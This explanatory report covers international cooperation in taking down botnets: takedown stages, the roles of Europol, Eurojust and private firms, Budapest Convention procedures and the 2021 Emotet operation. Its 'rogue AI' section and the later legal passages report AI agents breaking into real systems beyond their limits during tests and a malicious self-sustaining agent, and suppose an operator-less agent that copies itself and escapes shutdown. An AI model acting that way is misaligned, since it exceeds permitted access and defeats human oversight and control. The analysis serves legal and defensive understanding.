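# International Takedown Cooperation Against Malicious Systems That Run Across Borders

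## Taking down a malicious system that spans several countries

A takedown is coordinated action that stops a malicious system from working by seizing, redirecting or cleaning the machines and domain names it depends on. The usual target is a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords, knock websites offline and hide behind the internet connections of ordinary households. They also rent botnets to others, including ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. In the simplest design, every infected machine receives instructions from a command-and-control (C2) server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass instructions to one another, so no single server controls the network and there is much less to seize.

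Few malicious systems operate in only one country. An operator can live in one country, rent servers in three more and infect machines in a hundred without travelling, but nearly all the powers of police and courts end at their own country's border.

### Why one state is rarely enough

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to outlaw conduct from its power to enforce that law, and the two differ greatly in geographic reach. States claim the first power broadly. *Sovereignty and jurisdiction*, a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, gives the example of Malaysia, whose Computer Crimes Act of 1997 covers people of any nationality, inside or outside the country. Tanzania claims jurisdiction over any offence that uses or targets a computer on its soil, wherever the offender is. Several states may therefore have a valid claim to prosecute the same botnet operator.

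Enforcement is much narrower, because a state may normally search a building, seize a server or arrest a suspect on another state's territory only if that state agrees. The same rule may also apply to remote access. According to UNODC, accessing computers abroad without the host state's knowledge and permission violates its sovereignty, even when the investigator only wants to trace or stop an attack. There is some dispute about how well this rule applies to the internet. Lubin (2023), in *The prohibition on extraterritorial enforcement jurisdiction in the datasphere*, finds that rules based on territorial borders fit online policing badly, and distinguishes between different kinds of police conduct online.

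The standard route is mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one state asks another to gather evidence or carry out a measure for a criminal case. *Hacking Safeguard 9 Extraterritorality*, from the campaign group Privacy International's list of limits on government hacking, would forbid police to break into a foreign machine to bypass that procedure.

A takedown often needs the agreement of far fewer states than the number that have victims. SocksEscort routed criminals' traffic through hacked home devices, and investigators put its reach at more than 369,000 devices in 163 countries. Authorities in only four states (Austria, France, the Netherlands and the US) carried out the action against it in March 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol disrupts botnet funneling abuse material through home routers*. *Dutch Police and NCSC Operation Shuts Down A Botnet With 17M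 Devices* (2026), a private blog's second-hand account of an official announcement, describes a May 2026 case with at least 17 million infected devices, in which all 200 supporting servers were in the Netherlands. Dutch police seized some of the servers, and the hosting provider then shut down the whole infrastructure.

The first step in a takedown depends on the countries that hold the control servers and the domain names. An operator can anticipate this and put a server in an uncooperative jurisdiction, meaning a state that will not or cannot act on another state's request in time.

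### The stages of a takedown

Suppose someone has infected 60,000 home routers, whose owners live in forty countries, and rents three servers to run the operation. The first, in country A, sends the routers instructions. The second, in country B, takes over if the first fails, and the third, in country C, stores the passwords that the routers steal. The routers find the control server by looking up a domain name, and the company that runs the registry for its top-level domain is based in country D.

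**Detection** often starts outside the police, when a security company notices thousands of routers contacting the same address or when a victim complains. Cases that start with a complaint can be very slow. Help Net Security's *Police seize over 100 servers linked to investment fraud* (2026) describes a case that began when a German couple went to the police in 2022. Police did not seize the servers until autumn 2026. The target was a fraud network rather than a botnet, but the legal procedures were much the same.

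**Mapping** comes next. Analysts infect an isolated machine of their own and record which addresses it contacts, which gives them the domain name and the server in A. Prosecutors in A get a court order, and the hosting firm lets police copy the server's disk while the server keeps running. The copy shows connections to B and C. Police leave the server on because seizing it at this point would warn the operator. Real maps are much larger. Emotet, a botnet whose infrastructure police took over in January 2021, ran on several hundred servers across the world, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Different servers managed victims' machines, infected new ones, served other criminal groups and made the network harder to take down.

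Police in A cannot search or seize anything in B, C or D, so prosecutors in A then send **legal requests**. They ask B and C to copy the servers there and seize them on an agreed day, and they ask D for an order to the company that keeps the register. In each receiving state, an official checks the request against local law, which commonly includes dual criminality (the condition that the conduct be a crime in both states). The official then passes the request to a local prosecutor, who applies to a local court. Treaties, above all the Budapest Convention, set the terms. If C takes eight months, the others can either wait or go ahead without it, which leaves the operator with the passwords.

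**Seizure** has to happen everywhere at once. If the operator loses the server in A but still controls the spare in B an hour later, they can send every router a new address, and the investigators have to map the system again from the beginning. At the agreed hour, police in A, B and C disconnect the three servers, while the company in D changes the domain name's entry to point to a machine the investigators control. Redirecting infected machines' traffic to servers run by investigators or defenders is called sinkholing. The 60,000 routers keep sending requests for instructions but receive none, and each request gives the investigators the address of an infected machine.

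The routers still carry the malicious software, so the botnet can come back with most of its members if the sinkhole lapses or the software contains a second domain name that the analysts missed. Investigators can **clean** the routers in two ways. They can pass the addresses to the forty countries, where emergency teams and internet providers tell the owners, some of whom will do nothing. Or they can use remote disinfection, which means removing malicious software from a victim's machine by sending it a command or file over the network. Remote disinfection is much faster, but it means that police in A alter machines in forty states, most of which may never have agreed to this.

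After that, defenders **watch for a return**, because operators who remain free can rent new servers. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) records that StealC, a program that steals passwords, was one of three targets that police and prosecutors hit between 15 and 19 June 2026. Operation Endgame is a long-running international campaign against the services that give ransomware gangs their way into networks. In November the same campaign took another 102 StealC servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). In between, the operators had moved partly to a "bulletproof" host, meaning one that ignores complaints about its customers. Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* adds that this host was itself taken down in late October. Police announced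 no arrests in the November round.

### Who does what

National police and prosecutors do everything that needs legal force, even when headlines credit Europol, the EU's police agency, with "taking down" a botnet. Europol officers cannot arrest anyone. Ambos and Rackow (2023), in *Europol*, reject the idea of a "European FBI" because the agency has no executive powers, and the European Commission (2026), in its proposal for a new Europol law, leaves those powers with the member states. Europol supplies analysis and coordination. In the June 2026 action, it shared information among the national forces as events unfolded, gave technical support, and cross-checked evidence on who ran the servers and where the money went. In an earlier round in November 2025, national teams used a Europol command post to exchange intelligence on suspects and servers and to transfer seized data, according to Infosecurity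 Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*.

Eurojust is the counterpart for prosecutors and judges. It brought the authorities together to plan the June action and opened a channel for the judicial follow-up during the week. In the 2025 round it helped with a European Arrest Warrant and with European Investigation Orders, which largely replace mutual legal assistance between EU members and are meant to be quicker. In the investment fraud case, Eurojust set up two joint investigation teams, in which authorities from several states work on one case and share evidence directly, without a formal request each time. Europol sent forensic experts to Albania and Kosovo, and national police searched the 17 locations and made the seven arrests.

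Interpol has a far wider membership than Europol, including nearly every state in the world. It runs a communication system between national police forces and circulates notices, including red notices, which ask police to locate a wanted person and hold them pending extradition. Its staff make no arrests either, and each member decides how much weight to give a notice. Interpol is useful in a takedown mostly because it connects investigators with police in states that have no working relationship with Europol.

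National computer emergency teams (CERTs or CSIRTs) help victims. In the Emotet case, investigators notified the owners of infected machines through the worldwide network of these teams.

Private companies control many of the servers and domain names that malicious systems depend on. A hosting firm can disconnect a rented server in minutes. A domain registry, the company that keeps the master list for an ending such as .com, can redirect every machine that looks up a given name. Because the .com registry is an American company, a US court can order it to redirect a .com name even if the server is in a country that ignores US requests. Security and software companies also often detect infections before the police do. In the first two weeks of May 2026, Microsoft linked StealC and a companion program, Amadey, to more than 140,000 infected computers, according to Operation Endgame (2026), the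 campaign's website.

Sometimes a company carries out the central technical step as well. On 31 August 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike, working with the FBI and other partners, ran a sinkhole operation inside Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that dates from 2003. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports over 15,000 infected machines. The states involved acted against domains in their own regions. The US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists domain seizures in the United States and parallel action by Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania against domains hosted in Europe. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, worked with internet providers and computer emergency response teams to find and notify victims.

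### Three AI cases that call for different responses

Since the summer of 2026 the press has used "rogue AI" for at least three situations, and the machinery above fits them very unevenly.

In some cases, criminals use AI as a tool. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (2026) describes a malicious agent, found by the security firm Symantec, that hijacks exposed AI services. Its instructions let it take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. But people built the agent and set it to mining cryptocurrency on victims' machines, so there is someone to arrest, and an ordinary takedown makes sense.

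In some cases, a company's own agents act outside their limits on machines the company can switch off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its models getting into the real systems of three organisations during tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The company can stop its agents, or a regulator or court can make it do so, in principle without another state's consent. In practice, stopping them in time depends on the company's monitoring. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the Hugging Face intrusion to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity to 19 July.

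An AI agent without an operator is especially hard to take down. It keeps acting and obtaining computing power although no person or company directs it or can switch it off, so investigators have nobody to arrest. In every country where it runs, they would have to stop every copy or cut off something that all the copies need.

Nobody had publicly confirmed such an agent by late November 2026. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AI has already broken into systems and out of test environments, but that full escape is still hypothetical. The outside experts in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published at the end of October, broadly expected small models to be able to copy themselves in the near future. In November the US homeland security secretary raised the possibility that superintelligence had caused a series of outages, but IBTimes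 UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. An agent that hid well would also go unconfirmed, so the lack of confirmation is only moderate evidence that none exists.

The first and third cases may not stay distinct either. Symantec thought the agent it described was designed to sustain itself, since it searches for fresh access keys and each theft can support the next. A better version might keep running even if police arrested its operators.

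How useful takedown cooperation is against an agent without an operator then depends on whether states can find the machines, get the legal orders and act on them faster than the agent makes new copies, and on whether enough states take part. In the invented case, a refusal from country C left a criminal with some stolen passwords. If the system had been an agent of this kind, a copy would still be running in C, and that one copy might be enough to rebuild the rest.

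## The Budapest Convention: what one state can ask of another

In the invented router case, prosecutors in country A needed country B to seize a spare control server. Whether B has to help depends on what the two states have agreed. The main agreement on computer crime is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), better known as the Budapest Convention after the city where states signed it. The Council of Europe is an organisation of European states, separate from the EU, but many countries on other continents have joined the treaty. Each party agrees to outlaw the same core computer crimes, give its police matching powers, and use those powers on behalf of the others.

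Suppose A and B are both parties to the Convention. Police in A have found the address of the server in B and want that server taken offline on the same day as the other two.

### From the first call to the search

A state must be investigating a crime before it can ask another for anything. For a botnet, the relevant crimes are in Articles 2 to 6 of the Convention. Breaking into a router is illegal access, capturing passwords as they travel over the network is illegal interception, and installing the malicious software is data interference, because it alters data on the machine. Using the routers to flood a website until it stops working is system interference. Making, selling or possessing a program designed primarily for any of these purposes is misuse of devices. The Cybercrime Convention Committee, where the parties discuss how to apply the treaty, addressed botnets in a 2013 guidance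 note, which appears in the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019). The Committee concluded that creating a botnet always requires illegal access and altering data, and that every botnet is itself an illegal device under Article 6.

State B will later check that the conduct is a crime in both states (dual criminality). If both have put Articles 2 to 6 into law, that question is already mostly settled. Their laws can still differ, because a party may make breaking in a crime only if the intruder got past a security measure, or make altering data a crime only if it caused serious harm.

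Next, A calls B's contact point. Article 35 requires each party to have one that other parties can reach at any hour. The drafters modelled this 24/7 network on one that the G8 countries already ran. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), a non-binding guide to interpreting the treaty, counts the network among the convention's most important tools. B's contact point gives technical and legal advice and helps to preserve data, collect evidence and find suspects. How much its staff can do themselves depends on B's law. If they belong to a police unit, they must at least be able to quickly reach the officials who handle formal requests.

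The most useful thing A can get that night is expedited preservation, an order that stops anyone from deleting stored data while A prepares a formal request for it. Article 29 lets A make a short preservation request that names the requesting authority, the crime and the data, passes on what A knows about who holds the data, explains why preservation is necessary, and promises to send a formal request. B cannot insist on dual criminality for the crimes in the treaty. It can refuse only if it considers the offence political or thinks that complying would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The drafters dropped dual criminality here because service providers often kept traffic data for only hours or days, and A might know about a break-in long before it could describe the damage well enough for lawyers to compare two criminal codes.

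The hosting company normally keeps the data, and officials in B do not look at it yet. B must have the data preserved for at least sixty days, which gives A that long to file its formal request. Once the request arrives, preservation must continue until B decides on it, and the sixty-day period does not limit how long B can take.

Preservation does not stop the server, which keeps sending instructions to 60,000 routers. It can also delay a takedown, because a host willing to wipe the machine must first save its contents. If criminals control the host, the order also warns them. Article 29 requires B to tell A about this risk. A can then withdraw the request or ask for something more intrusive but safer, such as an immediate seizure.

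B may find that the operator reached the server through a company in another country. Under Article 30, B must quickly give A enough traffic data to identify that company and the path of the connection, so that A can contact the next country. Under Article 33, B must also help A collect traffic data in real time. For a botnet, this could be more useful than old records because it would show which machines are contacting the server now. If the operator connects through several countries, A still has to trace the route one country at a time, and a single state outside the treaty can end the search.

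A must make a formal request under Article 31 to get into the server itself. The article covers searching, seizing and disclosing data stored in B. If the two states have a mutual legal assistance treaty, that treaty governs the request. If they don't, Article 27 provides a basic procedure with a central authority on each side. A may send an urgent request by e-mail. Where Article 27 applies, a judge or prosecutor in A may also write directly to a counterpart in B, with a copy to B's central authority. B must respond faster if the data is especially likely to disappear, but the Convention sets no deadline.

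Under Article 27, a state requesting help can ask the other state to keep the request confidential, to avoid alerting the malicious system's operator. If the other state cannot do this, it must tell the requesting state, which then decides whether to go ahead.

B then handles the case much as it would one of its own. It does not have to carry out a search that its own police could not lawfully make, and it may require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct behind the search request is a crime in both states. Article 25 makes this test fairly easy to meet, because the conduct can count even if A calls it sabotage and B calls it fraud.

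B can still refuse on grounds in its own law, or on the two that Article 27 adds, which also apply to preservation: political offences and harm to essential interests. B may also postpone its help if acting now would damage an investigation of its own, which is quite likely in a takedown, since police in B may be watching the same server. Before refusing or postponing, B must consider helping in part or on conditions, and it must give reasons if it does either. The drafters wanted states to use these exceptions sparingly, but B judges for itself whether its essential interests are at stake. If A thinks B is abusing the exception, Article 45 provides for negotiation "or any other peaceful means", but the dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if B agrees, and none of this would help A within the week.

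A might prefer to skip B and log in to the server from its own territory. Article 32 permits this in only two situations. Police may access data that is open to the public, and they may obtain data stored in another party's territory if someone with lawful authority to disclose it freely consents. The Council of Europe's guidance note on this article gives the example of a suspected drug trafficker who is arrested with a mailbox open on a phone and agrees to let police read it. A botnet operator who is still free is unlikely to consent. Consent under Article 32 also covers only access to data, so it does not allow A to change or delete anything on the server. The drafters chose not to regulate other cases, and states still dispute what they may do in them.

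### Does B have to switch the server off?

The steps above produce evidence. Under Article 24, parties also extradite suspects for these crimes if the maximum sentence in both states is at least a year in prison. If B refuses only because the suspect is its own citizen, it must refer the case to its own prosecutors when A asks. But A wants the server stopped, and no article expressly requires a state to stop a malicious system at another state's request.

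The best argument that such a duty exists anyway starts from Article 19, which covers domestic police powers. Each party must let its police search computers on its territory and "seize or similarly secure" the data they find. Those powers include taking the computer away, copying the data, keeping it intact, and making it inaccessible or removing it from the machine. Police can also order an administrator who knows the system to help them get in. The power to make data inaccessible closely resembles a takedown power, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report suggests using it against virus programs, for example by encrypting them.

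Article 31 repeats the phrase "seize or similarly secure" for requests between states, and according to the drafters, each party must be able to do for others what Article 19 lets it do for itself. B must therefore have the legal power to remove the server or lock its contents, and A may ask B to use that power.

That reading seems right, but it does not guarantee the result that A wants. Under the treaty, copying data counts as seizing it. If B copies the disk, hands over the copy and leaves the server running, it has seized the data, and A has little ground for complaint. These powers also exist for specific criminal investigations, and the drafters did not mean seizure to be final deletion, since a suspect may get the data back when the case ends. Article 19 also does not mention some of the usual takedown tools, such as redirecting a domain name to a sinkhole or sending a clean-up command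 to thousands of infected routers.

The Committee could have used its guidance notes to fill the gap. Its note on botnets covers offences and penalties article by article, but not how one state should help another shut a botnet down. By November 2025 the Committee had adopted fourteen guidance notes, according to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes* (2025), and none is about takedowns. The ransomware note deals with criminalising, investigating and prosecuting ransomware, according to Digital Watch's *New guidance note by Council of Europe’s Cybercrime Convention Committee*.

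The Budapest Convention does not expressly require a party to shut a system down, although it does require every party to have powers that can have that effect. The lack of an express duty may hardly matter between friendly states, because the state hosting the server often has victims of its own and its police want the server gone too. It matters with a reluctant party, which could meet its obligations and still leave the server running.

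### How long it takes, and the shortcuts

When the Committee assessed mutual legal assistance in 2014, it found that responses typically took 6 to 24 months, longer than the weeks or months the drafters had expected. The Council of Europe records that the Committee followed up the recommendations from its assessments, but this is not a newer measurement, and the 2014 figure may not describe current response times. The figure also covers mutual assistance in general, so it is a poor guide to how quickly two motivated police forces can act when they have planned an operation together. It is more useful as a warning of how long A may wait if its request joins the ordinary queue.

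States that trust each other have created shortcuts, most of which let investigators deal directly with a company in the other country. The Second Additional Protocol to the Convention is the broadest of these as written. It would let investigators ask a foreign registrar who registered a domain name and obtain a customer's details from a foreign service provider, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence*. It also provides for joint investigations and faster help in emergencies.

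States have been slow to ratify the protocol. In November 2025 the Committee made bringing it into force a top priority for the next two years, according to the Council of Europe's *33rd T-CY Plenary adopts Workplan 2026–2027* (2025). Costa Rica then became only the fourth state to ratify it, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026), which covers April to June 2026. The protocol needs five ratifications and then a waiting period of at least three months, so it could not have taken effect before the last months of 2026. The Committee already has a template for asking who registered a domain name, which the Council of Europe's *T-CY Plenaries* lists among the documents from the June 2026 meeting.

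Since August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let judicial authorities in one member state directly order a service provider in another to produce data. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. Agreements under the US CLOUD Act of 2018 let British and Australian authorities send orders for data in serious criminal cases directly to American companies, and American authorities can do the same with British and Australian companies.

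If one of these routes covers the hosting company, A could learn within days who rented a server while it is mapping the botnet. Going by the 2014 figure, that could otherwise take half a year or much longer. But an order to hand over a customer's records does not disconnect the customer, so A still needs B to act against the machine. The emergency procedures in the protocol and the EU regulation depend mainly on danger to someone's life or safety, so they might not cover an AI agent that was quietly copying itself from server to server until it had hurt someone or seemed about to.

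### Who is in and who is out

On 2 June 2026 the Convention had 82 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Two more states had signed without ratifying, and 13 had been invited to join. Membership has grown quickly outside Europe. Cameroon, Ecuador, Fiji, Rwanda and New Zealand have joined since late 2023, and Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

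China, India and Russia are the largest states outside the Convention. Russia stayed out even while it was a member of the Council of Europe. Under Article 37, a country that is not a member of the Council and took no part in the drafting can join only if the Council invites it, and every existing party must first agree to the invitation.

Membership only roughly predicts whether a state will help. A party may be slow or obstructive, and a non-party may cooperate under another treaty or because it also wants the botnet shut down. But if country C, where the third server is, has not joined, A has no right under the Convention to a contact point, to sixty days of data preservation or even to reasons for a refusal. The UN Cybercrime Convention has similar provisions, and some states outside the Budapest Convention could join it.

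### When nobody intended the harm

Each crime in Articles 2 to 6 requires a person who acts intentionally and without right. The Committee's botnet note assumes that intent will be easy to prove, and a person probably could not infect 60,000 routers by accident. An AI agent, however, might infect that many without anyone having intended it.

A lawyer in B could then argue that B owes A nothing. The treaty obliges B to help investigate computer crimes and collect electronic evidence of crimes, but if nobody meant the agent to break in, no one has committed a crime. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that system interference requires an intention to hinder the machine seriously. It also says that misuse of devices covers only programs designed or adapted mainly for committing these crimes, a wording meant to exclude most tools that also have lawful uses. A general-purpose AI model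 is such a tool. The treaty uses technology-neutral language so that its offences cover future inventions, but a person must still commit the offence.

The most practical reply is that police rarely know at the start who did something or why. A can open an investigation against persons unknown, and Article 29 does not require it to name a suspect. A has to identify the crime it is investigating and summarise the facts, and the drafters expected that A might know little more than that someone had entered a computer. As long as it is reasonable to suspect a deliberate break-in, B's duties apply as usual. But a search in B needs the grounds that B's law would require in a domestic case, and every sign that the break-in was an accident weakens those grounds, so A's request could lose its legal basis as the investigation progresses.

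Companies are another possible answer, since Article 12 requires states to make them liable for crimes in the treaty, including when poor supervision allowed the crime to happen. But the crime must still be committed by a senior figure in the company or, where the fault is poor supervision, by another "natural person acting under its authority". An AI agent is not a natural person, so Article 12 does little when no person at the company committed the crime. The crime must also have been for the company's benefit, which would be hard to show for an agent that had escaped its control.

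The case for intent is stronger once people know what their system is doing. If police tell a developer that its agent is breaking into hospital computers, and the developer could stop it but doesn't because that would be expensive, it is hard to call the later break-ins unintended. The drafters left the meaning of "intentionally" to national law. Some legal systems require only that a person foresaw the result and accepted it, while others require more. A court would also have to decide whether leaving a program running counts as an act and, if not, whether the developer had a duty to step in. Hosting companies are less likely to be liable. Under the treaty, a provider without criminal intent does not become an accomplice when malicious code passes through its systems, and it has no duty to monitor them. The treaty leaves open whether a host would be liable if it kept renting servers to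 the agent after a clear warning.

Now suppose everyone knows that a firm in A developed the agent, and copies are running on hacked servers in B. In the first days, police cannot rule out that an employee released it on purpose, so B has to preserve data and deal with A's requests. Then the firm hands over its logs, which show that the release was accidental. If the firm can still shut the copies down and refuses, A has a decent case based on the argument from notice. If the firm cannot, this is an agent without an operator. Nobody intends what it is doing, warning the firm changes nothing, and Article 12 does not help A. B's duty is then at its weakest, although A cannot stop the copies in B without B's help.

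B can still choose to help, because the treaty sets a minimum. States could also close much of this gap without amending the treaty, because the duty to cooperate extends beyond the crimes it defines to any crime committed by means of a computer. If A and B both made it a crime to release such an agent through negligence, the duty would apply again. Criminal law may still not be a complete answer. Bartoli, in *Cybersecurity and the Fight against Cybercrime*, argues that it has already proved insufficient against the growing number of threats, and that the EU has moved towards preventive administrative rules. A regulator's order to secure or disconnect a system need not depend on anyone's intent.

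The Council of Europe has started work on parts of this problem. In December 2024 the Committee set up a working group to study AI, cybercrime and electronic evidence and make recommendations (Council of Europe, *T-CY Working Group on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Draft terms of reference ask whether existing criminal law and the Convention apply (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe also asked its general crime committee to draft a legal instrument on criminal liability for the use of AI, which it expected by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the secretariat was collecting states' answers to a questionnaire, which appear in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

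A's legal position is better if nobody knows where the agent came from. Investigators who find break-ins on a hundred servers may be unable to tell an accident from an attack, and malicious software usually does come from someone who meant to release it. A can honestly describe a suspected crime by persons unknown, and B would struggle to show that no crime had taken place. That could remain true for months, or permanently. If investigators later find that a gang released the agent and then lost control of it, the original crime was still intentional and B still has to help investigate it. The arguments about company liability and notice are of little use here, because A can identify only the companies hosting the copies.

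The treaty is least suited to a case where the agent rents a server in B with money it earned lawfully, because that copy of the agent has not broken into anything in B. A can still request the data on the server if it is evidence of a break-in elsewhere, since the treaty covers electronic evidence of any crime. B could then send A a copy of the disk and leave the agent running without breaching any express duty in the treaty.

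## Emotet, 2021: seizing a botnet's control servers

No treaty expressly required the countries that held Emotet's main servers to shut the botnet down, but this hardly mattered because they wanted it gone. Police from eight countries took it over on 26 January 2021, after investigations dating back as far as 2018, and in April a file from German police removed it from victims' computers. Emotet was back by November. Conditions for international cooperation are rarely this favourable, so its return is stronger evidence of the limits of takedowns than a botched operation would be.

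### How Emotet worked

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing from bank customers. Around 2017, according to *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023), its operators moved fully into distributing malware for other criminals. They infected as many computers as they could and sold the access.

Infection usually began with an email that seemed to come from a company or someone the victim knew. It carried a Word document, or a link to one, and was disguised as an invoice, a shipping notice or information about COVID-19. If the victim opened the document and enabled macros (small programs inside Office files), the macro downloaded Emotet, typically from an ordinary website the gang had hacked. Infected machines then sent more of these emails, and Emotet tried to spread to other computers on the same network. *Emotet Illuminated*, by the network company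 Lumen, cites reports that Emotet once accounted for about 60% of all spam with a malicious payload.

The buyers installed their own software, including TrickBot, which stole bank logins, and Ryuk, which encrypted victims' files for ransom. Emotet infected a North Carolina school district in 2017, leaving it without a working network for about two weeks and costing it more than $1.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

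British investigators traced $10.5 million moving through the Emotet gang's accounts on one virtual-currency platform over two years, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). The gang spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure over the same period, so the cost of new servers was unlikely to keep it out of business.

Emotet's control servers formed several tiers. Infected computers contacted the first tier, which consisted mostly of hacked machines belonging to other people. *Taking Down Emotet*, by Team Cymru, a security company that tracks malicious servers, describes Emotet as three botnets, each with its own first-tier servers. Every copy of the program carried a list of up to 100 of these servers and tried them in turn until one responded. Losing a few first-tier servers therefore barely disrupted the gang's operation. The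 second and third tiers were a better target, because police who got into them could replace the software that infected machines downloaded.

Dutch police also found backup files on some of the servers. According to PrivacyWeb, a Dutch site that carries the police statement in English, the gang could have used such backups to resume work fairly quickly. If a few first-tier servers had survived, the gang could probably have restored a backup on new machines and regained control of the computers it had already infected. Investigators had to cut off the gang's access to those computers as well as seize its servers.

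### The preparation, 2018 to 2021

Germany's federal police (the BKA) and a cybercrime unit of the Frankfurt prosecutors opened their investigation in August 2018, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). They began with servers in Germany that spread the malware and controlled victims' machines. Data from those servers led them to others elsewhere in Europe. They used mutual legal assistance to get the data stored on those servers, which exposed more of the network.

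The National Crime Agency says it spent nearly two years mapping Emotet with its partners, so its own work began in early 2019. Dutch police and prosecutors opened a case in July 2019 and used their legal hacking powers to get inside Emotet's servers. From early 2020 the Dutch were in close contact with the other seven countries through Europol and Eurojust, so all eight worked together for only about the last year of the investigation. The familiar figure of two years is the British one, while the investigation lasted 18 months by the Dutch count and 29 by the German.

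Emotet kept running during this time. Foreign police working with the FBI gained lawful access to some of its servers and identified the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers apparently infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021. Acting before all the servers had been identified would have spared some of those victims, but it would have risked leaving the gang enough servers to recover.

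### 26 January 2021

German officers seized 17 servers in Germany. The Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized others in response to German requests for mutual legal assistance. Such requests can ordinarily wait many months, but several states carried them out on one agreed day after a year of joint planning.

Ukrainian police searched premises in the Kharkiv region, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine Says Group Of Banking Hackers Exposed After Causing $2.5 Billion In* (2021). AIN.UA's *Cyber police exposes hackers who stole $2.5 billion* (2021) reports that they took computers, bank cards, cash, and ledgers of passwords and access keys. The German authorities said the measures in Ukraine had let investigators take control of Emotet's infrastructure from one of its suspected operators. The Dutch statement puts more weight on the central servers in the Netherlands. A senior Ukrainian officer,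 quoted in the Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian cyberpolice dismantles international hacking scheme*, called his force the "locomotive" of the operation. These accounts may describe different parts of one takeover, but each country gave its own police the leading role.

Accounts of the arrests differ. Ukrainian police identified two Ukrainians who kept the infrastructure running, but on 27 January said only that they were taking measures to detain them. Sources told Krebs on Security (2021), a journalist's site on computer crime, that police had arrested several suspects in Europe, and Boyarchuk and colleagues write that Ukraine apprehended two people. Nobody reported the arrest of the core group, which Krebs on Security says most observers placed in Russia.

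Infected computers regularly fetched updates from the botnet, and police used this feature to cut them off from the gang. On about 26 January, police replaced the Emotet software on servers they controlled with their own file, which infected machines downloaded as an update. The file changed each machine's settings so that it could contact only police servers, which logged the address of each machine that connected. German police passed the addresses to the federal cybersecurity office, which told the network operators, who were asked to tell their customers.

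According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the operation affected only what Emotet's operators had installed on the machines and did not extend to the owners' information. The file did not remove or disable TrickBot or any other program that a buyer had already installed.

### The removal in April

The police file had a timer. Analysts first read its date as 25 March, but the code counts months from zero, so month 3 means April, as Hasherezade and Segura of the security company Malwarebytes explain. On 25 April 2021 the file deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that started Emotet, then shut the program down. Emotet's program file stayed on the disk, with nothing left to start it, because the police file tried and failed to move it to a temporary folder, according to Malwarebytes' analysis in TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

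The three-month wait probably helped the victims. Infected machines kept reporting to police until Emotet was removed, so their owners could learn that other malware might be there too.

The number of machines the file cleaned is uncertain. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* gives roughly one million, but that is closer to the number due for cleaning. Segura pointed out in Duo's *Law enforcement update kills Emotet on infected devices* that police could count the machines that fetched the file but could not assume the removal ran on all of them, given the long delay. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), a notice from an American water industry security group, mentions doubt about whether the April removal included machines in the United States, though the January file was certainly meant to reach them. Running police code on computers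 abroad is legally contested.

### Reconciling the numbers

The official statements give very different sizes for the botnet, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Main servers, two of them in the Netherlands | PrivacyWeb |
| 17 | Servers seized in Germany | BornCity |
| About 100 | First-tier control servers active just before the takedown | Team Cymru, Krebs on Security |
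| More than 90 | Servers across which Emotet ran, by the Ukrainian count | AIN.UA |
| At least 700 | All servers taken down worldwide | National Crime Agency |
| More than 50,000 | Infected systems redirected to police servers, as of April 2021 | TechTarget |
| More than 1 million | Infected systems known to Dutch investigators | PrivacyWeb |
| About 1.6 million | Addresses of apparently infected computers, April 2020 to January 2021 | U.S. Department of Justice |

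The server figures are compatible. Three main servers were at the top, about a hundred first-tier servers dealt with victims at any one time, and the rest of the 700 presumably included machines that spread the malware or served the gang's customers. The British total also includes other criminal servers the agency had identified, some of which may not have been Emotet controllers.

The 1.6 million is a running total over nine and a half months, so it should be larger than the number of machines infected on any given day. It may also overstate the number infected over the whole period, since one computer can appear under several internet addresses. The BKA's 50,000 may cover only Germany, because the agency's January statement referred to German victims' systems. If it covers the whole world, police redirected far fewer machines than the headline numbers.

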